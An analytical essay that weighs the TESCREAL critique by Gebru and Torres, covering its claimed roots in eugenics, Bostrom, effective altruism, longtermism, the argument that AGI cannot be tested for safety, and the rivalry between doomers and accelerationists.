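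Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Gebru and Torres allow for this in their paper, which says, by Globaia's account, that not everyone associated with an ideology holds all its views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideas. Brennan is mostly answering Torres's other writing, which is less careful.

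Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. Some of the tenets are incompatible. Extropians believed in "dynamic optimism" and regarded pessimism as a self-fulfilling prophecy, whereas Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone. But philosophies with incompatible tenets can still have a common ancestor, as Catholicism and Protestantism do, so the objection weakens the claim that these philosophies form a single bundle more than the claim that they share a history. "Conspiracy theory" is also the wrong name, because the argument is about influence, which does not require people to coordinate or even to know where their ideas came from.

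### Huxley and the eugenicists

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the improvement of humanity through breeding. Eugenicists wanted people they considered fit to have more children and everyone else to have fewer. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, and Nazi Germany sterilized and killed far more.

Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarizes how they distinguish it from a second wave, which relies on newer technologies such as genetic engineering. In the second wave, people would choose to improve themselves or their children without state compulsion.

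The biologist Julian Huxley connects the first wave to transhumanism. He popularized the word in 1957, writing that the human species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity", and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Globaia's digest wrongly dates his development of transhumanism to his presidency, which began two years after his essay came out. The mistake barely weakens the argument, because Huxley had already been the society's vice-president from 1937 to 1944, and in 1946 he wrote that UNESCO, the new United Nations agency he was about to lead, should examine eugenics with great care.

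The evidence for this link is a shared person, Huxley, and a shared idea, that humanity should deliberately improve itself. The idea is stronger evidence than the person, since Huxley also helped found the World Wildlife Fund, and few people would call it a eugenic organization for that reason. His 1957 essay is largely about ending the poverty and ill health that keep people from realizing their possibilities. But he also wrote in it that the quality of people matters more than their quantity, and he wanted a policy to restrain population growth, so his eugenic views are easy to see there.

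The theologian Oliver Dürr also finds eugenics in the history of transhumanism. His article is part of a series on the TESCREAL ideologies, so he may have started from Gebru and Torres's account, and his agreement is not fully independent of it.

### From Huxley to the Extropians

The evidence linking Huxley's essay to Extropianism, which began thirty-one years later, is much weaker. Both Huxley and the Extropians wanted people to become more than human, but this similarity doesn't show that the Extropians got the idea from Huxley.

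A citation of Huxley by More or Morrow would help support the claim of descent. Bostrom quoted Huxley's essay in a history of transhumanist thought published in 2005, but by then the movement was old enough that its members might look for predecessors. The quotation shows that transhumanists were willing to claim Huxley as one, but not that More and Morrow got their ideas from him in 1988.

The Extropians also drew on libertarian economics, computing, and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). In *Transhumanism* (2022), the anthropologist Abou Farman places claims about the human mind at the core of the movement. The hope of moving a mind into a computer, for example, comes more from computer science than from ideas about breeding.

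The two waves also differ over compulsion. The Transhumanist FAQ, which Bostrom edited, calls the old programs of forced sterilization entirely contrary to transhumanism. Compulsion is much of what made first-wave eugenics a crime, so Gebru and Torres concede a lot when they describe the second wave as voluntary. They can still object that parents who freely choose "better" children may act on a belief that disabled people are worth less, and that only the rich may be able to afford the choice.

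Sennesh and Hughes object to this part of the history on different grounds. They argue that transhumanism also has a left-wing tradition, which an account centered on Silicon Valley libertarians leaves out. Two left-wing British scientists published transhumanist ideas in the 1920s. J. B. S. Haldane imagined children growing in artificial wombs, and J. D. Bernal imagined human brains living in space in mechanical bodies. Hughes has an interest in the matter, since he belongs to that tradition and used to run the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and Pearce founded.

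But transhumanism can have both left-wing and eugenic ancestry. In 1939 Haldane and Huxley both signed a statement in *Nature*, often called the Geneticists' Manifesto. The signatories looked forward to the genetic improvement of humanity, but they rejected racial prejudice and said that nobody could compare people's genetic worth until society gave everyone roughly equal opportunities. So Sennesh and Hughes have a good answer to the view that transhumanism is inherently right-wing or racist, but not to the claim that it descends from people who believed in eugenics.

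### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the rest of AI's history

The link between the Extropians and the modern debate about AI is the best-documented one in the TESCREAL account. Some of the same people took part in both, and their messages survive. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s. Bostrom later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and wrote *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and then LessWrong.

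But people bring only some of their ideas from one group to the next, and they pick up others elsewhere. The idea behind most warnings about superhuman AI is older than Extropianism. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker, wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". Turing had suggested in 1951 that thinking machines might eventually take control. Neither argument depends on improving human beings, by breeding or any other means.

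This supports an objection from Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence, who called TESCREAL "highly polemical" and said it ignores many strands in the history of AI that don't fit the narrative. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". That may be so, but the reply does not answer the complaint about missing strands, which anyone can check against the history.

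The summary of Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, dates the movement to the early 1990s and traces it to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as well as twentieth-century eugenics. Nikolai Fyodorov, who founded Russian Cosmism, wanted humanity to use science to resurrect everyone who had died and then settle them in space. Resurrecting everyone is nearly the opposite of choosing who should be born. If part of the bundle's vision of immortality in space comes from Fyodorov, that part did not come from eugenics.

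To link Rationalism to eugenics, Gebru and Torres cite what they see as its obsession with intelligence and IQ. First-wave eugenicists used IQ tests to sort people into the fit and the "feeble-minded", so the two movements share an interest in intelligence and a way of measuring it. But schools, armies and clinical psychologists have used the same tests, so this resemblance alone does not show descent. A community that started with questions about how minds work would probably have discussed IQ whatever its ancestry.

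### Effective altruism and longtermism

Effective altruism had other origins. A small group of philosophers and people from charities coined the name at Oxford in 2011, according to *Information Visualization for Effective Altruism* (2022). Many of them had taken up Peter Singer's 1972 argument that people in rich countries ought to give much more to prevent suffering in poor ones. MacAskill's academic definition of the movement tentatively treats the good as impartial welfare, meaning that a benefit counts equally no matter who receives it, which a first-wave eugenicist could hardly have accepted.

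The evidence connecting effective altruism with transhumanism is again mostly personal ties. Bostrom was very influential among effective altruists, and Ord worked at his institute. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) also found that six of the seven references in an early essay by Brian Tomasik, a writer on the possible suffering of computer programs, were to people associated with transhumanism or effective altruism. But a keyword search for transhumanism in the wider literature matched only 15 items, or 5.6 percent. The two communities read each other's work, at least on subjects that few other people were writing about at the time.

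Longtermism has much closer ties to Bostrom. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, list him first among its recent proponents, citing his papers of 2003 and 2013, followed by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, the economist Tyler Cowen, and Greaves, MacAskill and Ord. They note that all the recent defenses appeal to the astronomical scale of the future. Gebru and Torres can therefore support this link with a shared person, citations and a shared idea.

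Bostrom's version of the idea also uses transhumanist assumptions. He estimated that the accessible universe could support 10⁵⁸ digital people. Longtermism does have transhumanist ancestry, but the argument for it works without these assumptions. If humanity stayed on Earth for another million years, with a steady population of 8 billion and lives of 80 years, there would be 12,500 lifetimes in succession, or 100 trillion people. That is smaller than Bostrom's figure by a factor of 10⁴⁴, but it is still 12,500 times the number of people alive today.

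Gebru and Torres also find a moral resemblance between longtermists and first-wave eugenicists. The eugenicists justified sterilizing living people by the benefit to future generations, and longtermists, on this reading, would also sacrifice present people for the future of the species. Bostrom once wrote that a disaster short of extinction could be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Greaves and MacAskill wrote that in evaluating actions we can "often" ignore, "in the first instance", their effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years. Globaia's version of this quotation leaves out both qualifications.

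Brennan thinks that Torres takes thought experiments of this kind out of context. Yudkowsky once argued that it would be better to torture one person than to let an unimaginably large number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. Nobody could ever face that choice. Moral philosophers often invent repugnant cases to expose conflicts between principles and intuitions, such as whether to tell the truth to a Nazi who asks about the Jews in your basement. Brennan suspects that Torres's real objection is to analytic moral philosophy.

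Bostrom's sentence fits this defense. He was comparing a disaster from which humanity could recover with one from which it could not, not recommending a massacre. But Brennan admits that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some conclusions of moral philosophy outside the classroom, and that the danger comes from this. Brennan answers that they stop before the monstrous conclusions. They call this "getting off the crazy train", although few of them can explain why they get off where they do, and a reader of Torres might find this answer less reassuring than Brennan does.

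The resemblance to eugenics is also too broad to prove descent. Brennan points out that anyone who wants higher gas prices now to keep an island above water in a century is asking living people to give something up for people who don't yet exist. The eugenicists' version was abhorrent because they took away other people's ability to have children and chose the victims by supposed worth. Longtermists have not proposed anything like that.

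### Bostrom's email and other evidence of prejudice

In 1996 Bostrom, then 23, sent a message to the Extropians' mailing list about how to state controversial opinions. His example was a crude sentence claiming that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He said he liked the sentence and thought it was true, and used a racial slur to illustrate how most people would hear it.

Bostrom published the message himself in January 2023, with an apology, after he learned that someone was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material. He repudiated the email as disgusting and said it did not represent his views, then or now. He also wrote that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term. He said only that the question of whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups was outside his expertise. Many critics wanted him to say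 that the original claim was false, which he had not done. Oxford investigated, and Bostrom says the university told him it did not consider him a racist.

Two weeks later, Torres responded in Truthdig with *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, using the email to argue that longtermism is closely tied to eugenics. Gebru wrote on social media that Bostrom's entire career had been about "raising awareness" of "dysgenic pressures", the supposed tendency of less intelligent people to have more children. This is a great exaggeration, but Bostrom did list "dysgenic" pressures among the existential risks in a 2002 paper, together with nuclear war and a takeover by a superintelligence. He added that IQ scores had been rising, and that human evolution was probably too slow for the problem to matter before other developments made it irrelevant.

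The email is strong evidence of what Bostrom was willing to write in 1996, and some evidence of what he expected his readers to tolerate. According to Globaia's digest, Gebru and Torres cite other messages from that year in which leading figures on the list ranked races by intelligence. Some members worried that the media would brand transhumanists as neo-eugenicists or neo-Nazis. That worry can be read as an admission, or as a small group's ordinary fear that outsiders will misrepresent it. Finding out how common such views were would require a random sample of the archive, because a search for offensive messages will find some in most large collections.

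The evidence is weaker for groups further removed from the list. Effective altruism did not exist in 1996, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations, condemned Bostrom's words when they became public.

Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, revealed that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a score called PELTIV, for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". People who worked on poverty or climate change scored low, and people who worked on AI scored highest. A candidate with an IQ of 100 would lose points, and only an IQ above 120 would earn any. IQ tests are designed so that about half of people score below 100 and only about 9% score above 120. The organization was apparently deciding whom to cultivate, as an employer might, and was not ranking races or telling anyone whether to have children. But it was a strange score for a movement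 that says everyone's welfare counts equally, and it is better evidence about effective altruism than anything Bostrom wrote before the movement began.

Gebru and Torres also say that leading Rationalists have publicly worried about dysgenic trends and have approvingly cited Charles Murray, a co-author of *The Bell Curve*. More recently, *The Guardian* reported that a self-described "liberal eugenicist" attended a conference at a venue used by Rationalists and effective altruists. So racial and genetic theories of intelligence have found a more tolerant audience in parts of these communities than they would in most universities, though this evidence doesn't show how many members agree with these theories.

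### Descent and present belief

A movement or field can descend from eugenics without holding eugenic beliefs. Modern statistics is an example, since Galton and his successor Karl Pearson invented some of its basic tools partly to study heredity. Someone with no connection to Huxley can also arrive at eugenics. To show that the TESCREAL movements are eugenic now, a critic has to look at what their members believe and do.

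A 2014 paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman on selecting embryos for intelligence gives Gebru and Torres a better case against Bostrom than the email does. Bostrom and Shulman estimated that parents who chose the most promising of ten embryos could raise their child's IQ by about 11.5 points. Such selection is second-wave eugenics by Gebru and Torres's definition, and many bioethicists outside these movements would call it liberal eugenics and defend it. It is fair to call it eugenics, as long as the word isn't used to suggest forced sterilization.

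Effective altruists have also spent a great deal of money on malaria nets, mostly for children in Africa. Many first-wave eugenicists complained that charity kept alive people they considered unfit. If the two movements share a value system, it is hard to explain why effective altruists pay to save people whom eugenicists would have left to die.

Torres has also argued that if powerful people in rich countries carried out the longtermist program, they would get much the same result as the old eugenicists, with less liberty, more inequality and stronger white supremacy. This prediction about effects could be true or false regardless of whether longtermism descends from eugenics, so Torres would have to support it with evidence about what longtermists propose and what their proposals would do.

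DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* says that the goal of building general AI has roots in eugenics and that "as a result" racism, classism, ableism and sexism remain widespread in the movement to build it. The history does not establish that causal link. Prejudice is common in many professions with no historical connection to the Extropians, and the people who build AI are disproportionately wealthy men, which might explain some of it. A researcher could compare the attitudes of AI developers who have belonged to the TESCREAL movements with those of colleagues who have not. If the first group turned out to be no more prejudiced than the second, the roots in eugenics would explain very little of the prejudice.

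Gebru and Torres wrote mainly about the race to build AI, but other writers have since applied the history to people who warn about AI. *Whose Safety?* presents it as the intellectual roots of the AI safety movement. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes a broader version, in which some critics trace all concerns about alignment to eugenics. That version cannot be right, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to their fears through decades of work on neural networks. Many of the researchers in Katja Grace's survey were worried too. Some had surely read Bostrom, but nobody has shown that most of them got the idea from him, let alone from Huxley.

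## Whether the TESCREAL movements act as one today

Movements with a common origin can diverge, so Gebru and Torres need other evidence for their claims about the present. They argue that the TESCREAL ideas drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do almost any mental task a person can. They also argue that people who fear AGI and people who want it sooner both expect it to bring either utopia or doom. DAIR adds that the movement to build AGI centralizes power and uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

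Some of these claims could be true without the others. For example, the ideas could have started a race that money now drives, and people who want the same future can still spend their careers opposing each other.

### Belief and profit

On a podcast by Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres said that profit is enough to explain what most companies do, such as fossil fuel companies, but explains at most half of what AI companies do. Google, Microsoft and Amazon invested because they expected to make money. In Torres's view, the founders of the leading labs wanted to build AGI because they thought it would be the most important event in history.

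The early history of DeepMind supports this. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, Shane Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to the editors of a 2007 book, one of whom was the cosmist Ben Goertzel. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis, who approached the investor Peter Thiel for money after that year's Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky's institute had helped start. Hardly anyone in 2010 expected to make money from AGI soon, so belief is a better explanation than profit for why these people began.

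TESCREAL ideology is a weaker explanation for what the companies do now. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI then grew to a reported $10 billion. A company with a product that successful has enough commercial reason to build a better one, whatever its founders think about posthumans. A company that passed up a more profitable, narrower product to keep working on AGI would be better evidence of ideology.

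Torres also said that without these ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now". But the proposal for the 1950s workshop that launched the field already aimed at machines capable of the most advanced human thought. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with no obvious connection to the Extropians, also says it is trying to build AGI. Hendrix suggested that Silicon Valley had shaped China's vision of the future too. He may be right, but in that case the ideas have spread far beyond the movements, and the race to build AGI could continue without those movements.

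### The argument against undefined systems

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's ancestry or motives. They write in their paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, that "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety".

1. Engineers test a product against a specification, which states what the product is for, where it has to work and how much error is acceptable.
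2. A system with one task, such as diagnosing a disease, can have a specification.
3. AGI cannot, because it should be able to do any task in any circumstances, and its own builders disagree about what it is.
4. Nobody can therefore say which tests would be enough.
5. Companies should build systems with defined tasks instead.

Suppose a tester gives a program 3,000 chest X-rays, chosen at random from those that hospitals take, and it makes no dangerous mistakes. By a standard rule of thumb, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of such mistakes is below 3 in 3,000, or 0.1 percent. This works only because the tester knew what to sample. A system that might draft a contract today and run a laboratory tomorrow has no agreed set of tasks to sample from.

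Gebru and Torres's example is Galactica, a model for scientific work that Meta released in November 2022. Meta said it could summarize papers, solve math problems "and more". According to Globaia, the public demo lasted three days because users got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism. The example shows that users can find failures that developers missed. It is weaker evidence that the model's generality caused those failures, since a system built only to summarize papers could also make things up.

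Some people who work on making AGI safe accept the premise. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on alignment, the writer recalls an old engineering job where everyone knew what each part had to do, such as measuring a quantity at fixed intervals within set limits of noise and drift. The writer asks what an AI as capable as Jeff Bezos should be doing at any given time, and answers that nobody knows, which "is the whole point". People want such a system partly because they can't specify in advance everything it should do.

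Yudkowsky reaches a similar practical conclusion. He thinks nobody should build superhuman AI, because nobody knows how to make it safe. Gebru would not put it that way, because she regards talk of superintelligence as hype. But if general systems can't be tested for safety, that is a reason to worry about them, and a stronger one if they become as powerful as Yudkowsky expects.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. A tester who can't prove that a model is safe may still be able to show that it is dangerous, for instance by checking whether it helps people make a pathogen, though passing such a test would prove much less than failing it. People also rely on general-purpose workers without testing them for everything. A hospital can't observe a new surgeon in every possible emergency, so it uses exams, supervision and the power to dismiss. Gebru and Torres could reply that one bad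 surgeon harms relatively few patients, whereas millions of people may use copies of the same model.

A compromise would be to allow general models but test them separately for each use. OpenAI took much the same position on GPT-3 in its paper to EU officials. But separate tests would put much of the responsibility on hospitals and employers instead of the company that built the model, and that would bring back the accountability problem that worries Gebru.

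Promising a general system can also hurt companies that build systems for defined tasks. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, which translates Ethiopian languages, reported that investors walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete. Globaia adds that the big models perform poorly in those languages. This is one executive's explanation for not getting funding, but if it's accurate, investors chose a worse product because its makers claimed it could do everything.

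Researchers can accept the engineering argument without accepting that the TESCREAL movements form a single bundle. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also asks the field to adopt specific engineering goals. Some of the same researchers wrote *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which warns that skeptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as "more homogenous and congruent than it actually is".

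### Doomers and accelerationists

In a 2023 discussion for Truthdig, Torres divided the TESCREAL movement into "doomers", who think AGI will probably kill everyone, and accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and think the danger is small. Torres said both groups imagine people becoming digital, living forever and settling space, and differ mainly in how likely they think disaster is. Gebru called utopia and apocalypse "two sides of the same coin".

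The camps could share the same values and still disagree about building AGI because they estimate the chance of extinction differently. Suppose everyone agrees that utopia is worth 100 and extinction is worth −100. If AGI leads to extinction with probability p and to utopia otherwise, building it has an expected value of 100 − 200p. Someone who puts p at 5 percent gets 90 and would build it, while someone who puts p at 80 percent gets −60 and would try to stop the first person.

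Yudkowsky himself apparently moved from one camp to the other mostly by changing his estimate of the danger. He once wanted the Singularity to come as soon as possible, and Globaia notes that he had predicted it would arrive in 2025. Torres says he grew more anxious in the early 2000s.

But people who share values can still take opposite sides. Two engineers may both want a dam but disagree about whether it will burst, and that disagreement matters more to the people living below it. The camps also disagree about delay. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent, but thinks ten more years of safety research would cut it to 1 percent, should wait unless the harm from delay would outweigh the benefit of the lower risk.

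*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes Marc Andreessen's claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls this a longtermist obligation, similar to OpenAI's talk of "massive risks". But the deaths he lists come from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. Most of the people he wants to save are already alive or soon will be, so someone with no interest in the distant future could make the same argument.

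The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman uses the term TESCREAL critically, as Gebru and Torres do, but he writes in Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* that both camps sincerely believe the actions they propose could affect countless future people. If he is right, neither camp is merely pretending to hold its views to help the other.

Elon Musk is Gebru's best example of someone on both sides. She argues that he predicts an apocalypse whenever he can't control the company trying to build AGI. He did so around the time Google bought DeepMind, and again in March 2023, when he signed an open letter asking for a pause after Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI. Gebru said he announced his own company, xAI, the next day. He actually announced it in July, as Globaia's timeline suggests, but he had registered it two weeks before the letter came out, which makes her point stronger.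 This is evidence only about Musk, however, and most of the letter's other signatories did not start AI companies.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are harder for the critics to explain. Gebru, who had known Bengio for years, said that he was not in the bundle but "all of a sudden" became a doomer after talking to Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute. She connected Hinton to the bundle through his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. These contacts may have influenced the two scientists, but Torres had just recalled that longtermists tried for years to convince such scientists and failed. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds soon after AI models improved dramatically, and Hinton said at the time that the improvement was his reason. If talking to a believer is enough to explain a scientist's fear, the critics can explain any scientist's fear this way, whatever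 evidence the scientist gives.

### Who belongs to the bundle now

Gebru said that TESCREAL people "all go to the same conferences" and take part in one another's movements. She recalled hearing, more than ten years earlier, that Thiel had given the keynote at an effective altruism conference. Torres pointed out that Bostrom's institute had shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

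These connections are real, but several have ended. The Extropy Institute shut down in 2006, the last Singularity Summit was in 2012, and Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in April 2024. The main remaining connections are LessWrong, the effective altruism conferences and a few large donors, which link Rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists. Extropianism and cosmism are much less visible.

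Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made this objection on the podcast *The Bayesian Conspiracy* in December 2024. "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them," he said. He also manages a conference venue that Rationalists and effective altruists use, so he would probably have met some cosmists if cosmism were an active part of either community. His remark is good evidence that he doesn't work with a cosmist movement, but it does little to show that the people around him reject cosmist ideas. He has no doubt met people who hope to upload their minds and settle the galaxy, which is much of what Goertzel's manifesto recommends.

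Surveys of ordinary members show more varied priorities than a list of leaders does. In the 2019 survey of effective altruists by Rethink Priorities, a research group within the movement, global poverty was the most popular single cause. When respondents had to choose among broader areas, about 40 percent chose the long-term future, more than chose any other area, though not a majority. More involved respondents were also more likely to favor longtermist causes. Gebru and Torres could fairly say that involvement matters more than numbers, because the most involved members tend to run the organizations.

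The politics are also mixed. Just over 70 percent of effective altruists in that survey placed themselves on the left or center-left, and only about 3 percent on the right or center-right. In Scott Alexander's 2014 survey of LessWrong, about 39 percent of respondents chose social democratic, 28 percent liberal and 25 percent libertarian. Gebru and Torres have said that Donald Trump's second presidency supports TESCREAL ideals, largely because of his alliance with Musk. But hardly anyone in the movement calls themselves conservative, and Trump has called its main fear a hoax.

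In LessWrong's 2013 survey, fewer than a third of respondents called themselves effective altruists, and more respondents named an engineered pandemic than AI as the most likely cause of a global catastrophe. All these surveys are old and relied on volunteers. Concern about AI has since grown in both communities, so a new survey might find them closer together.

### One community or several

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues make a narrower claim than Gebru and Torres. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they argue that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of the things that hold this community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

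Their introduction describes how this might work for a computer science student who joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, gets career advice from people in the movement, takes a job building language models, and reads the community's forums after work. At each stage, the student learns from people who already agree that AI is the most important problem. This could happen without anyone giving orders, so it is a more plausible explanation of the movements' unity than a plot.

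Ahmed told Hendrix that people wearing effective altruist merchandise had told her they liked the community but didn't agree with all the ideas. She also said some computer science professors took money from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund to get out of a semester of teaching, and thought of it as an ordinary grant. Ahmed sees this as a way for an ideology to spread unnoticed. But it also means a map of grants and memberships will include people who don't share the beliefs.

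She has since become more critical. The show notes to Computer Says Maybe's *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describe a community that keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency, much of it rooted in fear that China will build AGI first. That fear is common in Washington, though, including among many people outside the LessWrong community. Observers closer to the field share some of her concern about insularity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, AI safety researchers may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its baggage.

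Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately left parallel groups, such as the AI ethics community, out of their study, so it is hard to know how unusual the AI safety community is. Their paper appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's. Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said that earlier reviewers had complained of generalizing about people, and that he had wanted to resist such pressure. Small fields often work like this, but if shared venues, friends and assumptions are enough to make AI safety one community, the same standard applies to its critics.

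People in the same community can seriously disagree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The experts were asked to give their own views instead of deferring to others. When asked about the movement's mistakes, some said it had supported the leading AGI companies and so encouraged a race, while others said it had campaigned for an unhelpful pause.

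### Safety and power

Three books from 2025 make the strongest recent versions of the claim about power. In *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker says that technology billionaires believe in "technological salvation". He thinks the belief attracts them because it reduces every problem to a technical one, promises endless growth for their businesses, and lets them feel that they can transcend all limits, including death. He also argues against the predictions themselves, saying for example that Mars is a terrible place to live. This is useful because a vision could appeal to billionaires and still be true.

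Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* relies on interviews with about 260 people, many of them current or former OpenAI employees. Hao compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires, which took land and labor while claiming to bring progress. She had earlier reported for *The Wall Street Journal* on Kenyan workers who filtered violent and sexual text for ChatGPT. Gebru cited that article in the Truthdig discussion, including one worker's account that he had lost his family because of his mental state after five months on the job. According to *TIME*, some of these workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour.

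This is strong evidence that a company can talk about benefiting humanity while treating some people badly. It doesn't show that talk of extinction made the treatment possible, because clothing and electronics companies have used badly paid workers abroad without it. Hao's reporting also complicates the idea of a single movement. She describes factions of "Boomers" and "Doomers" inside OpenAI and the board's attempt to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. Two of the four directors who voted to remove him had ties to effective altruism. He returned within days with the support of Microsoft and most of the staff.

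In *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that doomers and boosters both help to sell AI, because both treat it as inevitable and enormously powerful. Bender and Hanna tell readers to ask what a system automates, what goes into it and what comes out. This advice is close to Gebru and Torres's demand for defined tasks, but it isn't independent support, because Hanna is director of research at Gebru's institute and Bender co-wrote a well-known paper with Gebru on the dangers of large language models.

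*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds the same theme of inevitability in essays by Altman and Dario Amodei. It says they present AGI as the next stage of a history that nobody chose, which makes opponents seem to be resisting progress. This idea is very useful to a company because it replaces the question of whether to build AGI with the question of who should build it. But the camps differ most on whether AGI is inevitable. People who campaign for a ban think governments could stop it, and Amodei's proposal for a speed limit assumes they could at least slow it down.

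Gebru thinks talk of superintelligence hides ordinary corporate conduct that existing agencies could regulate. She would require companies to show that they had not used stolen data and to use people's work only if they opt in, and she would make it harder to exploit labor. None of this conflicts with a law against catastrophic risk. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a definition of the field as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which would cover biased software as well as extinction. A company gains an advantage when it can choose a narrower definition and then judge its own success.

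Safety advocates have mostly backed bills, such as SB 1047, that would make companies more accountable. Anthropic's leaked draft bill is better evidence for DAIR's claim, but safety advocates were among the first to attack it.

### What would count against the bundle

Brennan asks whether the label TESCREAL tells us anything. One test is whether it helps us to predict what people will do.

| If the movements acted as one | What has happened |
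|---|---|
| **They would support the same laws** | The Center for AI Safety's sister organization co-sponsored SB 1047, while OpenAI and Andreessen's firm opposed it |
| **They would support the same campaigns** | Andreessen and Anthropic have financed opposing political networks |
| **Early patrons and their beneficiaries would still be allies** | Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million, but in lectures in 2025 he offered Yudkowsky as an example of a modern Antichrist |
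| **People who fear AGI would help to build it** | Anthropic's founders did, but others quit the labs or campaign for a ban |

The critics can account for some of this. *Whose Safety?* says that the threat of apocalypse has not stopped members of the bundle from building AGI, but drives them to build it first. That describes Anthropic's reasoning quite well, but not that of Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build it. The summary of Torres's later reference entry has the same problem. It presents the movement as believing that humanity must build AGI "as quickly as possible" while keeping it under its builders' control, which would exclude Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer, from the bundle.

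*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) is more careful. It says that longtermism can lead people either to criticize AI as an existential risk or to see AGI as necessary for humanity's future. This is probably accurate, but it means we can't tell from a person's longtermism which side they will take. If building AGI, slowing it down and trying to ban it all count as TESCREAL behavior, nothing a member does about AGI could be evidence against the theory.

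The critics have a stronger argument if they drop the claim that the movements act together and look at unintended effects. Yudkowsky's warnings apparently helped to create the companies he now wants to stop. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly teasing an opponent, but the meeting between Hassabis and Thiel supports the claim about DeepMind's funding.

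This version of the theory can be tested. Yudkowsky's institute is campaigning for an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI. If the campaign brings the labs more money and recruits, the critics will have good evidence that fear of AGI still serves the people who build it, but that claim will be very hard to defend if governments adopt the agreement and the labs have to stop.

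## Experiments and market evidence on distraction and hype

Some critics say that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms, or that the warnings advertise AI. Both are claims about how an audience will react, so researchers can test them without knowing what the speakers intended. They have tested the distraction claim on the public, but there is much less evidence about legislators, investors and customers.

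### The distraction claim

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Three days later, DAIR (2023) published a reply by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models the letter had cited. They wrote that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

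The four also agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, and had proposed some of them first. So a campaign about extinction can also include proposals that help with present harms.

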